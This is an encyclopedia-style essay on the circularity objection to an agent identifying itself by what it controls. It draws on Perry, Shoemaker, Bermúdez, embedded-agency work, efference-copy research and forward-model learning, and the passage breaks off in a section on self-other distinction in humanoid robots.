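# The circularity objection to identifying oneself by what one controls

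## What it means for an agent to pick itself out by what it controls

The circularity objection concerns how an agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, comes to think of itself as itself, rather than as some object that happens to be itself. On one proposal, the agent identifies itself by finding what it controls, so "I" refers to whichever thing in its picture of the world responds to its actions. The objection is that this is circular, because the agent must already know which actions are its own before it can tell what responds to them. The objection has no canonical text, and its premises come from the philosophy of language, the theory of causal models and the study of artificial agents.

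### World models and the missing "I"

A world model is an agent's internal representation of the variables in its world and how they affect one another. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the charge in a battery or the position of a door. Because the model links its variables, the agent can use it to make predictions. For example, a robot can predict that it will stop if it drives into a shut door.

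Suppose a warehouse has two robots of the same make, R1 and R2, and a planning program drives one of them. The program's world model includes both robots' positions, battery levels, wheel wear and routes from that morning. R1 is at the top of a ramp with its front wheels on the edge, while R2 faces an empty aisle. The program has to decide whether to send the command "forward", which would be harmless if the program drives R2 and disastrous if it drives R1. Nothing in the model specifies which robot the command will move. An engineer could add every physical detail of both robots without solving this problem, because each new fact would have the form "R1 is so" or "R2 is so". Adding that program number 7 drives R1 would not solve it either, because the program would still need to know that it is number 7.

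John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) made this gap famous with a story about Perry himself. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in that belief. If he had come to believe "John Perry is making a mess", he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when, are called indexicals. Perry calls them essential because an explanation of what somebody does loses its force without them.

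His other examples extend the point to complete descriptions. Two lost campers trust the same guidebook and would mark exactly the same sentences in it as true, yet they disagree about where they are, and they can do so even if the book is entirely accurate. Cappelen and Dever, in a 2013 book, call the whole topic an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are such indexicals, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* supports his view. Whoever is right, the warehouse program still has to send a command or hold it back, and its list of facts about R1 and R2 is not enough to determine which.

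Researchers on artificial agents reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), observes that an agent's hypotheses usually describe a world as if from outside, and calls them "views from nowhere", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It considers an agent that separates what it knows of itself by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. (The essay leaves open whether this is the right structure, and expresses doubt that babies learn that way.) It adds that no agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes the agent, since the self-model alone would have to be as large as the agent. Real models are therefore partial, but as the warehouse example shows, the problem with "I" would remain even in a complete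 model.

### Finding oneself on a screen

A player starts a video game and sees six identical figures wandering about, one of which she controls. She cannot tell which by looking, so she pushes the joystick left and right and watches for the figure that moves with it.

This kind of control nearly defines an on-screen character. In an essay on video games, Sandifer describes the earliest and most common form of the avatar as a graphic that responds directly to the player's actions. In *The computational self*, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposes that people also solve "the avatar problem" in ordinary life. On Paul's account, they match what they perceive and feel of their bodies against third-person representations of themselves, and so come to represent themselves as one embodied agent in the world.

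Psychologists have run the joystick case as an experiment. In *Developmental changes in action-outcome regularity perceptual sensitivity* (Nobusako, Wen and colleagues, 2022), 200 children aged 5 to 16 each used a touchpad while watching three identical black dots on a screen. All three dots started, stopped and changed speed with the child's finger, so only their direction could show which one the child controlled. Two dots followed the directions of somebody else's pre-recorded finger movements. The target dot followed a blend of the recording and the child's own movement, with the child's share ranging from 0% to 100%. After ten seconds the dots froze and the experimenter asked which one the child had felt they were controlling. The researchers then calculated the share each child needed to pick the right dot two times in three, halfway between guessing and certainty. The average was 58%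 across all ages and 46% for nine-year-olds. For five- and six-year-olds it was 102%, more than full control, which means that the fitted curve for at least some of them did not reach the two-in-three mark even when the dot followed only their own movement. Picking oneself out by what one controls is evidently a skill, and one can control something to a greater or lesser degree.

Adults use control to identify themselves mainly when easier cues are unavailable. In *Which one is me?*, Khamis, Becker and colleagues (2018) showed twelve people, in groups of four, a large projection that represented each of them as an abstract object, a stick skeleton, a silhouette or a mirror image, and asked them to find themselves as fast as they could. Most recognised their mirror images on sight, without needing to move. One woman noticed that hers was always the leftmost figure and used that from then on.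 The abstract objects didn't look like the participants, so people first waved their arms. When nothing on the screen responded, they walked about and compared their own path with the paths on the screen. Some watched all the moving objects and tried to move in ways the others did not. For example, one participant stepped quickly forward and back when her neighbours drifted slowly sideways.

### The control description

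The warehouse program could use the player's method and fix the reference of "I" by the phrase *the system my actions control*, rather than relying on "I am R1" or "I am the robot on the ramp". This phrase, the control description, is a candidate for the bridging hypothesis that links what the agent knows from inside to the robots, dots or bodies in its model.

Part of the appeal of identifying oneself by what one controls is that an agent can do it without having a name or knowing what it looks like or where it is. The description still fits the agent when any of these change, whereas descriptions by appearance and place can easily stop fitting. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved that day and gone to the A & P instead. The description then fits somebody else or nobody, although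 his belief that he is making a mess is still true. Shaving would not have changed which cart he was pushing, so a description based on that would still fit him.

The control description is also attractive because it ties "I" to what the agent moves, which the agent needs to know in order to choose. Choosing means comparing what would happen under each option, and that depends on what the agent moves. If the program takes itself for R2 when its commands go to R1, it will calculate the consequences of "forward" for a robot in an empty aisle and drive R1 off a ramp. A name or serial number helps only if the agent also knows that it moves the thing with that name or number.

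### Signal, action variable and controlled system

Talk of "my actions" runs together three things that a careful statement has to keep apart.

An agent sends a signal, such as a pattern of voltage on the wires to a motor or of impulses in the nerves to a hand. The signal travels along an output channel, the physical or formal route by which the agent's decisions leave it. The controlled system is the body, robot or on-screen figure that the signal moves. The action variable is the variable in the agent's world model that represents what the agent itself does, and it may do so inaccurately.

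| Case | Signal | Action variable | Controlled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player with a joystick | nerve impulses to the hand | "push left", in her picture of the game | one of the six figures |
| Warehouse program | voltage on the drive wires | the entry for the drive command in its model | R1 |
| Child with a touchpad | nerve impulses to the finger | "move my finger this way" | the target dot, in part |

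The signal an agent sends, the variable for that signal in its model, and the system the signal controls can each go wrong while the other two stay the same. If a drive wire works loose, the program still sends its signal and its model still has a variable for it, but the robot doesn't move. If a programmer has swapped "left" and "right" in the model, the signal still reaches the wheels, but the agent's predictions come out reversed. The sender and the controlled system can also be in different places, as when a program on a server drives a robot in another building. When someone says that an agent "knows its own actions", it matters whether they mean the signal, the variable or the thing that moves.

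### Intervention

Control also has to mean more than correlated movement. Suppose the game flashes an arrow, left or right with equal chance, and the player does what the arrow shows nine times in ten. Figure 1 follows her joystick, while figure 2 follows only the arrow. An onlooker will see figure 1 go left every time the stick does and figure 2 go left 90% of those times, so the two will look much alike even though she controls only figure 1.

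An intervention separates them. To intervene on a variable is to set it to a value regardless of its usual causes, and the notation for setting A to the value a is do(A = a). If the player decides to push left whatever the arrow shows, figure 1 still goes left every time, but figure 2 now goes left only half the time, which is how often the arrow points that way. In symbols, with A for the stick and Y for the movement of figure 2:

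P(Y = left | A = left) = 0.9, but P(Y = left | do(A = left)) = 0.5.

If the stick were pushed right regardless of the arrow, figure 2 would still go left half the time. Setting the stick makes no difference to figure 2's movement, so the stick does not control it. In general, A controls Y when the probabilities of Y's values differ between at least two settings of A. This definition is broad enough that the stick also controls the score, and perhaps the opponent's mood. Anyone who uses the control description to find a body therefore has to narrow it, for instance to what the action moves most directly.

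### Alexei, Emmy and the boundary of the agent

How easily we can say what an agent's actions are depends on the agent's position relative to its world. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with two characters they introduced in *Embedded Agents* (2018).

Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. His situation has a Cartesian interface, a fixed boundary, given in advance, across which an agent sends actions and receives percepts. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances, and Demski and Garrabrant call such agents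 "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. According to MIRI's essay, AIXI models its environment as having a slot for the agent to fit into.

Much of ordinary decision theory follows the same pattern. The usual formal model of an agent under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state of the world changes with each action and the agent sees only part of it. According to *Reverse-engineering the centered self*, such models, as ordinarily interpreted, do not explicitly represent an agent that solves problems from its own perspective, at its own place and time. The paper adds a step in which the agent centres itself on one representation of self and world before it plans.

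Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is a physical part of the world she models, with no boundary given in advance. She is made of the same matter as everything else, and because she is smaller than the world, her model of it cannot be exact. Alexei can poke his universe and see what happens, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her environment, so Demski and Garrabrant describe her as "the universe poking itself".

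Alexei and Emmy differ in how they can reason about an intervention, which sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. Nothing inside Alexei's game causes his button presses, so he intervenes on a button by pressing it. Emmy's movements have causes that her own model may include, such as the state of her circuits. If she knows herself well enough to be sure that she will not take the ten-dollar bill on the table, the probability of her taking it is zero, and the probability of any outcome given that she takes it is 0/0, which is undefined. An intervention avoids this division because it sets the action without using its probability, but someone must still specify which variable to set and which of its causes to disregard. Demski and Garrabrant count the reasoning an embedded agent needs here among the open problems of decision theory.

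Emmy's world may also contain copies of her. Suppose two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Whether the first robot should act as though its decisions control both depends, according to "Embedded Agency", on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". Alexei does not face this question, because he affects the game only through one controller.

In that controller, Alexei has an output label, which is something in an agent's design or data that marks a signal as the agent's own output. Examples include a line of source code that declares a certain number to be the motor command and the heading "action" over one column of a robot's log. Without the headings, the log would still contain the wheel currents, conveyor speeds and commands, but nothing in it would mark the commands as the robot's. A label can also be on the wrong column. For people, the feel of their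 own movements plays a similar role. The touchpad experiment relied on this, since the children had to search among three dots but not among fingers.

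## The objection step by step

The player who finds her figure by pushing a joystick already knows which way she is pushing, so she only has to look for what moves with it. According to the circularity objection, an agent that has only a world model containing commands, currents and wheel speeds must know which command is its own before it can use her method, and knowing this is already knowing something about itself.

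Reconstructed in numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. To apply the control description, an agent must find the system in its world model that depends on its actions.
2. To find what depends on its actions, the agent must know which variable in the model is its own action.
3. To know that a variable is its own action, the agent must already refer to itself.
4. Therefore an agent can apply the control description only if it already refers to itself, and the description cannot be what first gives "I" its reference.

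The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "know" means the same in premises 2 and 3.

Premise 1 comes from the wording of the description. Definitions in research on artificial agents often have the same wording. For example, a post titled *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as the probable events in its self-model that depend statistically on "her actions". A researcher can apply this definition from outside because they can see which actions are the agent's. An agent applying it to itself would first have to work out which actions are its own.

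For premise 2, suppose the warehouse program's model has three variables that something could set: the conveyor switch, the drive command of R1 and the drive command of R2. The parcels depend on the switch, and R1 and R2 each depend on their own drive command. Intervening on any of the three variables would show what depends on it, so "What depends on X?" has a definite answer for each choice of X. But "What depends on my action?" has no answer until the program identifies its action with one of the three. This is harder than it looks, because the program represents its action as a choice, whereas its model of the warehouse contains voltages. On this point, MIRI's essay cites a remark by Caspar Oesterheld that there is a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff".

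Premise 3 depends on a distinction between thinking about what is in fact oneself and thinking about oneself as oneself. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness*, Bermúdez imagines feeling no sympathy for whoever is about to get a parking ticket in central Cambridge, unaware that it will be him. His thought is about himself, but he would not express it with "I". The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda marked the difference with a star. "Bermúdez believes that he* will get a ticket" reports a belief that Bermúdez would express by saying "I will get a ticket". Without the star, the sentence can be true even if he has no idea that the unlucky driver is himself. Similarly, the warehouse program could have an entry for R1's drive command, which is in fact its own command, and still not know which robot "forward" will move. According to premise 3, it needs to know that the command is its own*, which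 is a thought about itself as itself.

### The regress

The program might try to identify its action variable by another description, such as "the variable that my decisions set". It would then need to know which decisions are its own. It could describe those as "the decisions made by the program on my processor", but then it would need to know which processor is its own. A description without "my", such as "the command sent by program number 7", doesn't solve the problem, because the program must still find out that it is number 7.

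Each identification therefore requires another one first. If every one of them rests on a description, the series never ends, and the program never completes the first identification. The program could also reason in a circle, identifying its actions as the outputs of the system it is, and that system as the one its actions control. More detailed descriptions solve neither problem. In a story of Perry's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, but still doesn't know who or where he is.

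Sydney Shoemaker set out a related regress in "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness" (1968). He argued that to identify something as myself, I have to find something true of it that I already know to be true of me. I may have learned that fact by identifying something as myself, but I can't have learned all such facts that way, because each identification would require an earlier one. So I must have some self-knowledge that doesn't depend on identifying an object as myself.

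Bermúdez explains the argument by splitting first-person judgments into parts. A baritone in a choir hears a tuneful voice, takes it for his own, and judges "I am singing in tune", but the voice is his neighbour's. His judgment combines "that baritone is singing in tune", which is true, with "I am that baritone", which is false. We can then ask whether the "I" in "I am that baritone" rests on a further identification. If it does, the same question arises for the "I" in that identification, so there must eventually be an "I" that rests on none.

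Shoemaker was developing a passage in Wittgenstein's *Blue Book* that bears directly on control. Wittgenstein distinguished two uses of "I". When I say "My arm is broken", he held, I can be wrong about whose arm it is, since after an accident I might mistake a neighbour's broken arm for mine. I cannot make that kind of mistake about who is in pain when I say "I have a toothache". His examples of the second use also include "I try to lift my arm". I could confuse the arm, which is the controlled system, with somebody else's, but I do not first notice an attempt and then work out that it is mine. If Wittgenstein was right, the player must identify her figure on the screen but need not identify herself as the one who is pushing. She then has a starting point for her search, but she did not get it from the control description.

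Philosophers still disagree about how significant this is. *Introspection and perception* (1988), a response to Shoemaker, accepts that people do not identify a self as the subject of their mental states, but argues that they often misidentify the states. The same could happen with actions. If a program's model swaps its "left" and "right" commands, the program is wrong about which command it is sending, but it has not mistaken another program for itself. Howell (2007), in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*, is more sceptical and rejects the notion of "immunity to error through misidentification", the technical term for Wittgenstein's point, as more confusing than clarifying. The regress does not depend on that notion, only on the claim that an agent cannot make infinitely many identifications before its first.

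Shoemaker's conclusion is also narrower than the objector's. The argument shows only that an agent cannot get all its self-knowledge from identifying its body by what it controls. If some of its self-knowledge does not rest on identification, the agent can still use that knowledge to identify its body in this way.

### The robot that leaks oil

The closest published text to the circularity objection is about perception. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis recast Perry's supermarket story with a robot, JP-B4, that sees oil on the floor and records that some robot is leaking. JP-B4 should go to the repair shop if it is the leaking robot, but not if the oil comes from another robot, KQ-C5. Anderson and Perlis argue that however detailed its description of the leaking robot, JP-B4 can't conclude "I am leaking oil" unless it also believes "I am F", where F is that description.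 It could not form any such belief without already having some grasp of itself.

They find the same difficulty when the robot needs to know where it is. Suppose JP-B4 had a system that listed the positions of objects in general. To find its own position in the list, the robot "would have to already know which object it was". If we replace the list of objects with a list of commands and ask which command is the robot's own, we get premise 2.

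Anderson and Perlis then try to build a robot that avoids this difficulty. They first place JP-B4 at the origin of its own coordinate system and add a rule that information about whatever object contains the origin goes under the token "JP-B4". This works for a laser range finder fixed to the body. With a movable camera, the same difficulty arises again, because the robot has to know another fact about itself, the camera's current position relative to its body, before it can place itself at the origin.

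Their solution is to give the robot sensors that measure only the robot itself. A joint-angle sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures only JP-B4's elbow, so its designers can have every reading filed automatically under "JP-B4" without the robot having to work out whose elbow it is. The regress ends because the designers have connected the sensor to the right token, not because JP-B4 has found a better description of itself. A wire from a planning program to a single motor could end the regress about actions in the same way.

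### As an objection about meaning

Premises 1 to 3 leave open what kind of problem the circularity is. On one version of the objection, the control description cannot explain what "I" means because it contains "my", which is also a first-person word.

Without "my", the description becomes something like "the system that the drive command controls", and an agent can doubt whether it is that system even while it is sure that it is making a choice. Howell (2006) makes a similar point about names in *Self Knowledge and Self Reference*. He can be certain that he is thinking and yet not accept that Robert J. Howell is thinking, because he might not believe that he is Robert J. Howell.

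Elizabeth Anscombe raised the same dilemma in 1975 for the explanation of "I" as the word each of us uses to speak of himself. If "himself" has Castañeda's star, it has to be explained using "I", so the explanation is circular. Without the star, the explanation also covers people who speak of themselves without realizing it, like Bermúdez in the parking ticket example. Anscombe concluded that "I" does not refer to anything.

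Bermúdez considers that conclusion bizarre, but he uses similar reasoning against what he calls the deflationary account of self-consciousness. On this account, explaining how people master the word "I" is enough to explain the ability to think about oneself as oneself. He tries several versions of the rule they would have to master. In one, a person who uses "I" refers to himself because he produced that particular utterance of the word. This version is closest to the control description, since it picks out a speaker by what he produces, much as the control description picks out an agent by what its actions move. But to use the rule with understanding, the speaker must know that *he** produced the utterance, which is already a thought he would express with "I". Bermúdez calls this explanatory circularity, because the thing to be explained appears in the explanation.

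He accepts that "I" refers to whoever produces it, and a linguist can state this rule without going in a circle. An explanation becomes circular only when it uses the rule to say what a speaker understands by "I". The control description has the same two uses. An engineer can say, truly and without circularity, that the program's "I" refers to the robot its commands move. The objection about meaning would prove only that the program's understanding of "I" cannot consist in its grasp of that description.

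A thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna suggests that people could also understand "I" without the description. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness*, a newly created person floats in a void with all his senses disabled, and Avicenna argues that he would still be aware of himself. He could not find out what his actions controlled, because he could not perceive their effects. Someone who believes that self-awareness begins with control will deny that the floating man is aware of himself.

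### As an objection about capacity

The objection can also concern how people acquire the ability to think of themselves. Bermúdez finds a second problem for the deflationary account here, which he calls capacity circularity. We cannot explain one ability by another if the second already requires the first. If a child must be able to think about herself as herself to master "I", then mastering "I" cannot be how she gained that ability.

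One might answer that some abilities come as a package. Bermúdez accepts that they do, citing Christopher Peacocke's term "local holism", but he thinks that a package in this case would leave no room for development. He relies on what he calls the Acquisition Constraint, the principle that if people really have a cognitive ability, there must be some explanation of how an individual could acquire it in the normal course of development. Suppose a child can use "I" with understanding at three. At some earlier time she could not, and the abilities she had then must have been enough for her to learn it. But if learning it requires thoughts about herself as herself, and only those who have mastered "I" can have such thoughts, then any earlier abilities that were enough to learn it would already have to include the ability itself.

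The control description leads to the same problem if premise 3 is true. Suppose a baby first comes to think of herself by discovering what she controls. To discover this, she must distinguish her own movements from everything else that moves and recognize them *as her own*. Premise 3 implies that she could then already think of herself, so the discovery can't have given her that ability. If this is right, nobody could acquire self-reference by applying the control description.

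The starting point might be innate. Bermúdez considers this possibility for the word "I" and thinks the theory that children are born with a universal grammar helps little, because that theory concerns syntax and the difference between "himself" with and without the star is one of meaning. An innate starting point seems easier to imagine for control, because a newborn would need only nerves that keep outgoing commands separate from incoming sensations, not a grammar of pronouns. Premise 3 concerns whether that separation already amounts to thinking of the commands as one's own.

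Bermúdez's solution is to reject the principle that we can analyse a kind of thought only by analysing the ability to put it into words. If there are simpler forms of first-person thought that need no language, a child can use them to learn "I". This would also weaken the objection about control, as long as one of these simpler forms comes before the search for what one controls. But Anderson and Perlis doubt that his solution would solve their puzzle, because they are asking what makes any representation, in words or not, a representation of oneself as oneself. Adding representations without words only gives them more cases to explain.

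The touchpad experiment gives a little evidence about which of these abilities children acquire first. Five- and six-year-olds, who have been saying "I" for years, were on average poor at picking out the dot that followed their own finger. That fits the objector's view that thinking of oneself comes first. But the task was hard, and the results show little about what a baby learns by kicking its legs.

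### As an objection about learning

The remaining version of the objection is that an agent could never learn from evidence what it controls, however long it watched. This claim is precise enough to test with a small calculation.

In a simple example, an agent faces two lights, L and R. At each step it tosses a fair coin to choose a bit *u*, 0 or 1, and sends it out. One light copies the bit at the next step, lighting up for 1 and staying dark for 0. The other follows an independent fair coin. The agent controls L but doesn't know which light it controls. It knows everything else about the setup, and it begins by giving "I control L" and "I control R" a probability of one half each.

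Suppose first that the agent keeps a record of *u*. L will match the previous bit every time, whereas R will match it only by luck, with probability 1/2 at each step. One mismatch is enough to refute "I control R". The probability that this false hypothesis survives ten steps is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024.

On average, the first mismatch comes at the second step. If R happens to match all ten times, the agent has learned nothing about which light it controls, but each further step has an even chance of revealing this.

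Now take *u* out of the record, so that the agent remembers only what the lights did. It still sends the bits and L still copies them. If the agent controls L, the probability of any particular ten-step sequence for L is (1/2)^10, because the bits came from a fair coin, and the probability of any particular sequence for R is also (1/2)^10. If it controls R, both figures are the same. So for every possible record of the two lights,

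P(record | I control L) = P(record | I control R) = (1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576.

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Here every observation is equally probable under both, so the agent still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, however many steps it takes.

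In this setting, then, the agent needs an output label. Something must mark *u* as its own output, or else "I control L" and "I control R" make exactly the same predictions about everything it can observe. A bare column of bits would let it discover that L copies that column, but to conclude "I control L" it must also treat the column as its own output. The result depends on the lights looking alike. If the agent sent 1 nine times in ten and knew that the light it did not control followed a fair coin, it could pick out its own light by how often it was on. But then that background knowledge would be doing the label's job. (What an agent can learn from unlabelled data in general is a harder question, on which there are formal results.)

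The calculation doesn't show that an agent with an output label knows anything about itself. A few lines of code could compare the *u* column with the columns for L and R, rule out the light that doesn't match, and print "I control L" without any understanding of "I". If a technician ran the same code on another machine's log, it could print the same words about a machine it had never been connected to. The heading "action" marks the agent's own output only if that column records the signal from the right wire.

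This reveals a gap between premises 2 and 3. The lights show that an agent must "know which variable is its own action" only in the sense that its calculations must use the right variable. Premise 3 is plausible only if knowing this means having the thought "this is what I do". An agent could have the first kind of knowledge without the second, just as JP-B4's readings go under the right token without JP-B4 judging whose elbow it is. Anderson and Perlis insist on this point about their robot, which sorts information as it does because of how it is built and would continue to do so even against its better judgment.

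The objector can accept all this and make a more modest claim. If the wiring connects the agent to *u*, then the control description picks out the light but not the agent. A defender of the description still has to explain where the output label comes from, and why an agent that has one should count as referring to itself.

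## The reply from learned forward models

An agent can keep a copy of the commands it sends. Such a record was enough for the agent with two lights to work out which light it controlled. Defenders of learned forward models can claim that the same method works for bodies. A forward model is a learned function that predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. An agent that trains one on its commands and observations will find that some parts of the scene change with its commands, while others change in the same way whatever it does. It controls the parts that change with its commands. The agent does not need to know beforehand which parts these are, or to have a thought containing "I" at any point.

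This reply is a reconstruction, because the research behind it was meant to explain perception and movement rather than the word "I". Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) come close to it in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They describe the neural circuits that filter out the effects of an animal's own actions as mechanisms for setting the boundary between self and world, and note that even relatively simple animals have them.

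### The copy of the command

The same receptors in your skin and joints respond whether you shake a tree branch or rest your hand on it while the wind shakes it. The German physiologist Erich von Holst used this example to distinguish reafference, the part of sensory input that the agent's own action causes, from exafference, the part that everything else causes. Signals from those receptors aren't enough to distinguish the two, so a nervous system that does so must also use other information.

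Eye movements show how this could work. When the brain commands the eye muscles to turn the eyes left, it also sends an efference copy, an internal copy of that command, to the systems that process vision. A forward model uses the copy to predict that the image on the retina will sweep to the right. A comparator subtracts this prediction from the actual motion, and the brain attributes any remainder to the world. If the prediction was right, there is no remainder and the room seems to stand still.

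The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that the world appears to move when you press gently on your eye. Your finger moves the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so there is no copy of a command from which to predict the shift in the image. Yet *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) points out that the pressing is also your own action. The mechanism tracks only commands sent through the nerves to the eye muscles, so even a shift caused by your own finger registers as movement in the world.

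### The fly with its head turned round

The classic evidence for the efference copy comes from a fly. If you place a fly inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes and rotate the cylinder, the fly turns with it by reflex, which keeps the stripes still on its eyes. When the fly turns on its own inside a stationary cylinder, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way. The reflex should then turn the fly back, but it turns without difficulty.

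A fly's nervous system may switch the reflex off during voluntary movement, or it may leave the reflex on and subtract the motion it expects. To find out which, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, so that the fly saw leftward motion as rightward and vice versa. If the reflex had been off, the fly would have turned as usual. Instead, it kept circling in whichever direction it started to turn.

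Subtraction explains the circling. Count motion to the right as positive, and suppose the fly turns left at speed v. Normally the stripes appear to move right at speed v, the efference copy predicts v, and the remainder is v − v = 0, so the reflex has nothing to correct. With its head rotated, the fly sees the stripes move left, so the remainder is −v − v = −2v. The reflex responds as it would to a cylinder rotating left at speed 2v and turns the fly further left, and the size of the remainder grows as the fly turns faster.

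The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reached the same idea independently in the same year. He rotated one eyeball of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other, and the fish swam in circles. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020), the circling stopped only when he destroyed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the brain, that received input from the rotated eye.

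It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the nervous system uses a copy of the command or the felt movement of the body. Researchers can separate the two in an animal that sends commands but cannot move. Fukutomi and Carlson describe a restrained cricket whose leg nerve produced bursts of activity, which were commands for steps the leg could not take. During these bursts, a neuron that responds to air flow was inhibited. Since the leg did not move, felt movement could not have caused the inhibition. In *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016) reported motor-related signals that silence a visual neuron associated with the stabilising reflex while a fruit fly makes a rapid turn in flight.

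The rotated fly sends its commands along the right nerves, and the copy of those commands also goes to the right place. Only the prediction is wrong, so the fly's nervous system attributes the fly's own turning to the world. The 1950 theory does not explain where accurate predictions come from. Flies may inherit theirs, but experiments suggest that people adjust theirs with experience, so the reply must also explain how an agent could learn them.

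### Learning from a mixture

Wilkins and Stathis, computer scientists at Royal Holloway, University of London, found a difficulty in that account. An agent never receives reafference on its own, because every observation mixes the effects of its action with the effects of everything else. If a forward model's training rewards accurate predictions, the model will learn anything that makes them accurate, including the effects of gravity, and not just the part the agent caused.

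Wilkins and Stathis give the example of a two-legged robot whose designers trained its forward model on flat ground. The robot then used the model to stay upright on slopes. But the model's predictions included the pull of the Earth's gravity, as though the robot's commands had caused it, and they remark that the robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars. The designers had decided what would count as self-caused by choosing the training ground.

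Their solution is to compare acting with doing nothing. They define a null action, such as pressing no button, and measure every other action against it:

effect of a given x = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(null) | x]

x is the current observation, X′(a) is the next observation if the agent takes action a, and X′(null) is the next observation if it does nothing. E is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Gravity affects both terms, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

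In their example, an agent tries to move one step forward into a space that may be occupied. If the agent starts at position 3 and the space is free, moving takes it to 4 and doing nothing leaves it at 3, so the effect of moving is 4 − 3 = 1. If the space is occupied, the agent stays at 3 either way and the effect is 0. If the agent is instead on a conveyor belt that carries it two positions forward whatever it does, and the path is free, moving takes it to 6 and doing nothing takes it to 5. The effect of moving is still 1, and the two positions gained from the belt count as external.

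The formula includes x because the effect depends on the situation. If the space is free 70% of the time, the average effect of moving is 0.7, a distance the agent never moves on a single try.

On any one step the agent either acts or does nothing, so it can never observe both terms of the difference. Wilkins and Stathis estimate the missing term with a neural network, f(x, a), which predicts how the observation will change. Training repeats four steps:

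1. The agent observes x, takes an action a and records the actual change, x′ − x.
2. The network predicts the change for doing nothing, f(x, null), which is its estimate of the external effect.
3. The algorithm subtracts this from the network's prediction for the action taken. The result, f(x, a) − f(x, null), is the estimate of the self-caused effect.
4. The algorithm adds the two estimates, compares the sum with the actual change, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

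The sum in step 4 is f(x, a), so training rewards accurate prediction of the whole change but does not directly reward the right split. The split depends on the steps when the agent happened to do nothing. The network generalises from those steps to what would have happened in other situations if the agent had done nothing.

The method worked in three simulated settings. In the first, a cart balances a pole, and the network correctly attributed the pull of gravity on the pole to the world. In the second, the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. The network's estimate of self-caused change picked out the pixels around the chicken, and its estimate of external change picked out the cars. It solved this version of the joystick player's problem without anyone marking the chicken. In the third, the agent could turn its view while standing on a platform that also turned. The network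 could estimate the effect of each rotation even when the two were in opposite directions and partly cancelled. The platform's colour gave it some help by indicating which way the platform would turn next.

### What the null action assumes

The network receives the action as a separate input, so its designers have already specified which number is the action and what values it can take. In the terms used earlier, the network has an output label.

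The designers also choose the null action. Corcoll and Vicente objected in an earlier paper that doing nothing has effects too. Wilkins and Stathis answer that those effects belong to the environment by definition. This is consistent, but the definition does not settle which action should count as doing nothing. For a hovering drone, doing nothing could mean switching the motors off or keeping them at their present speed. Staying in the air is the drone's own effect if doing nothing means switching the motors off, but it belongs to the environment if doing nothing means keeping their speed, and then the fall is the drone's effect if the motors stop.

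An agent that only wants to know what it can affect does not need to settle this. For any two actions a and b, the baseline cancels:

(E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(null) | x]) − (E[X′(b) | x] − E[X′(null) | x]) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(b) | x].

The drone's height depends on its motors whichever baseline the designers pick. They need the null action only to work out how much of a particular change the drone caused, and they can describe what the drone controls without knowing that.

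A more serious assumption is that no hidden cause influences both the action and what follows it. Recall the player who usually obeys a flashing arrow that figure 2 also follows. If the network's observations leave out the arrow, it will learn that pushing left rather than right raises the chance of figure 2 going left from 10% to 90%, although pushing has no effect on figure 2. If x includes the arrow, the network compares only steps on which the arrow pointed the same way, and the false effect disappears. Choosing actions at random would also remove the false effect.

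Wilkins and Stathis concede that this assumption may be unrealistic for animals. An animal's bodily state can affect what it does without the animal perceiving it, and the line between agent and environment is less clear for an animal than for a program. They also assume that the external part of a change is the same whichever action the agent takes, and that an action's effect does not drift over time, though it would in an ageing body.

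### A robot among other bodies

In Freeway, the programmers had at least told the network which number was the action. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, claim to need no identity label. They address what they call a chicken-and-egg dilemma, which is close to the circularity objection. A robot seems to need some idea of what its body is like before it can pick that body out in a scene, but it can't learn what its body is like without knowing which body to look at.

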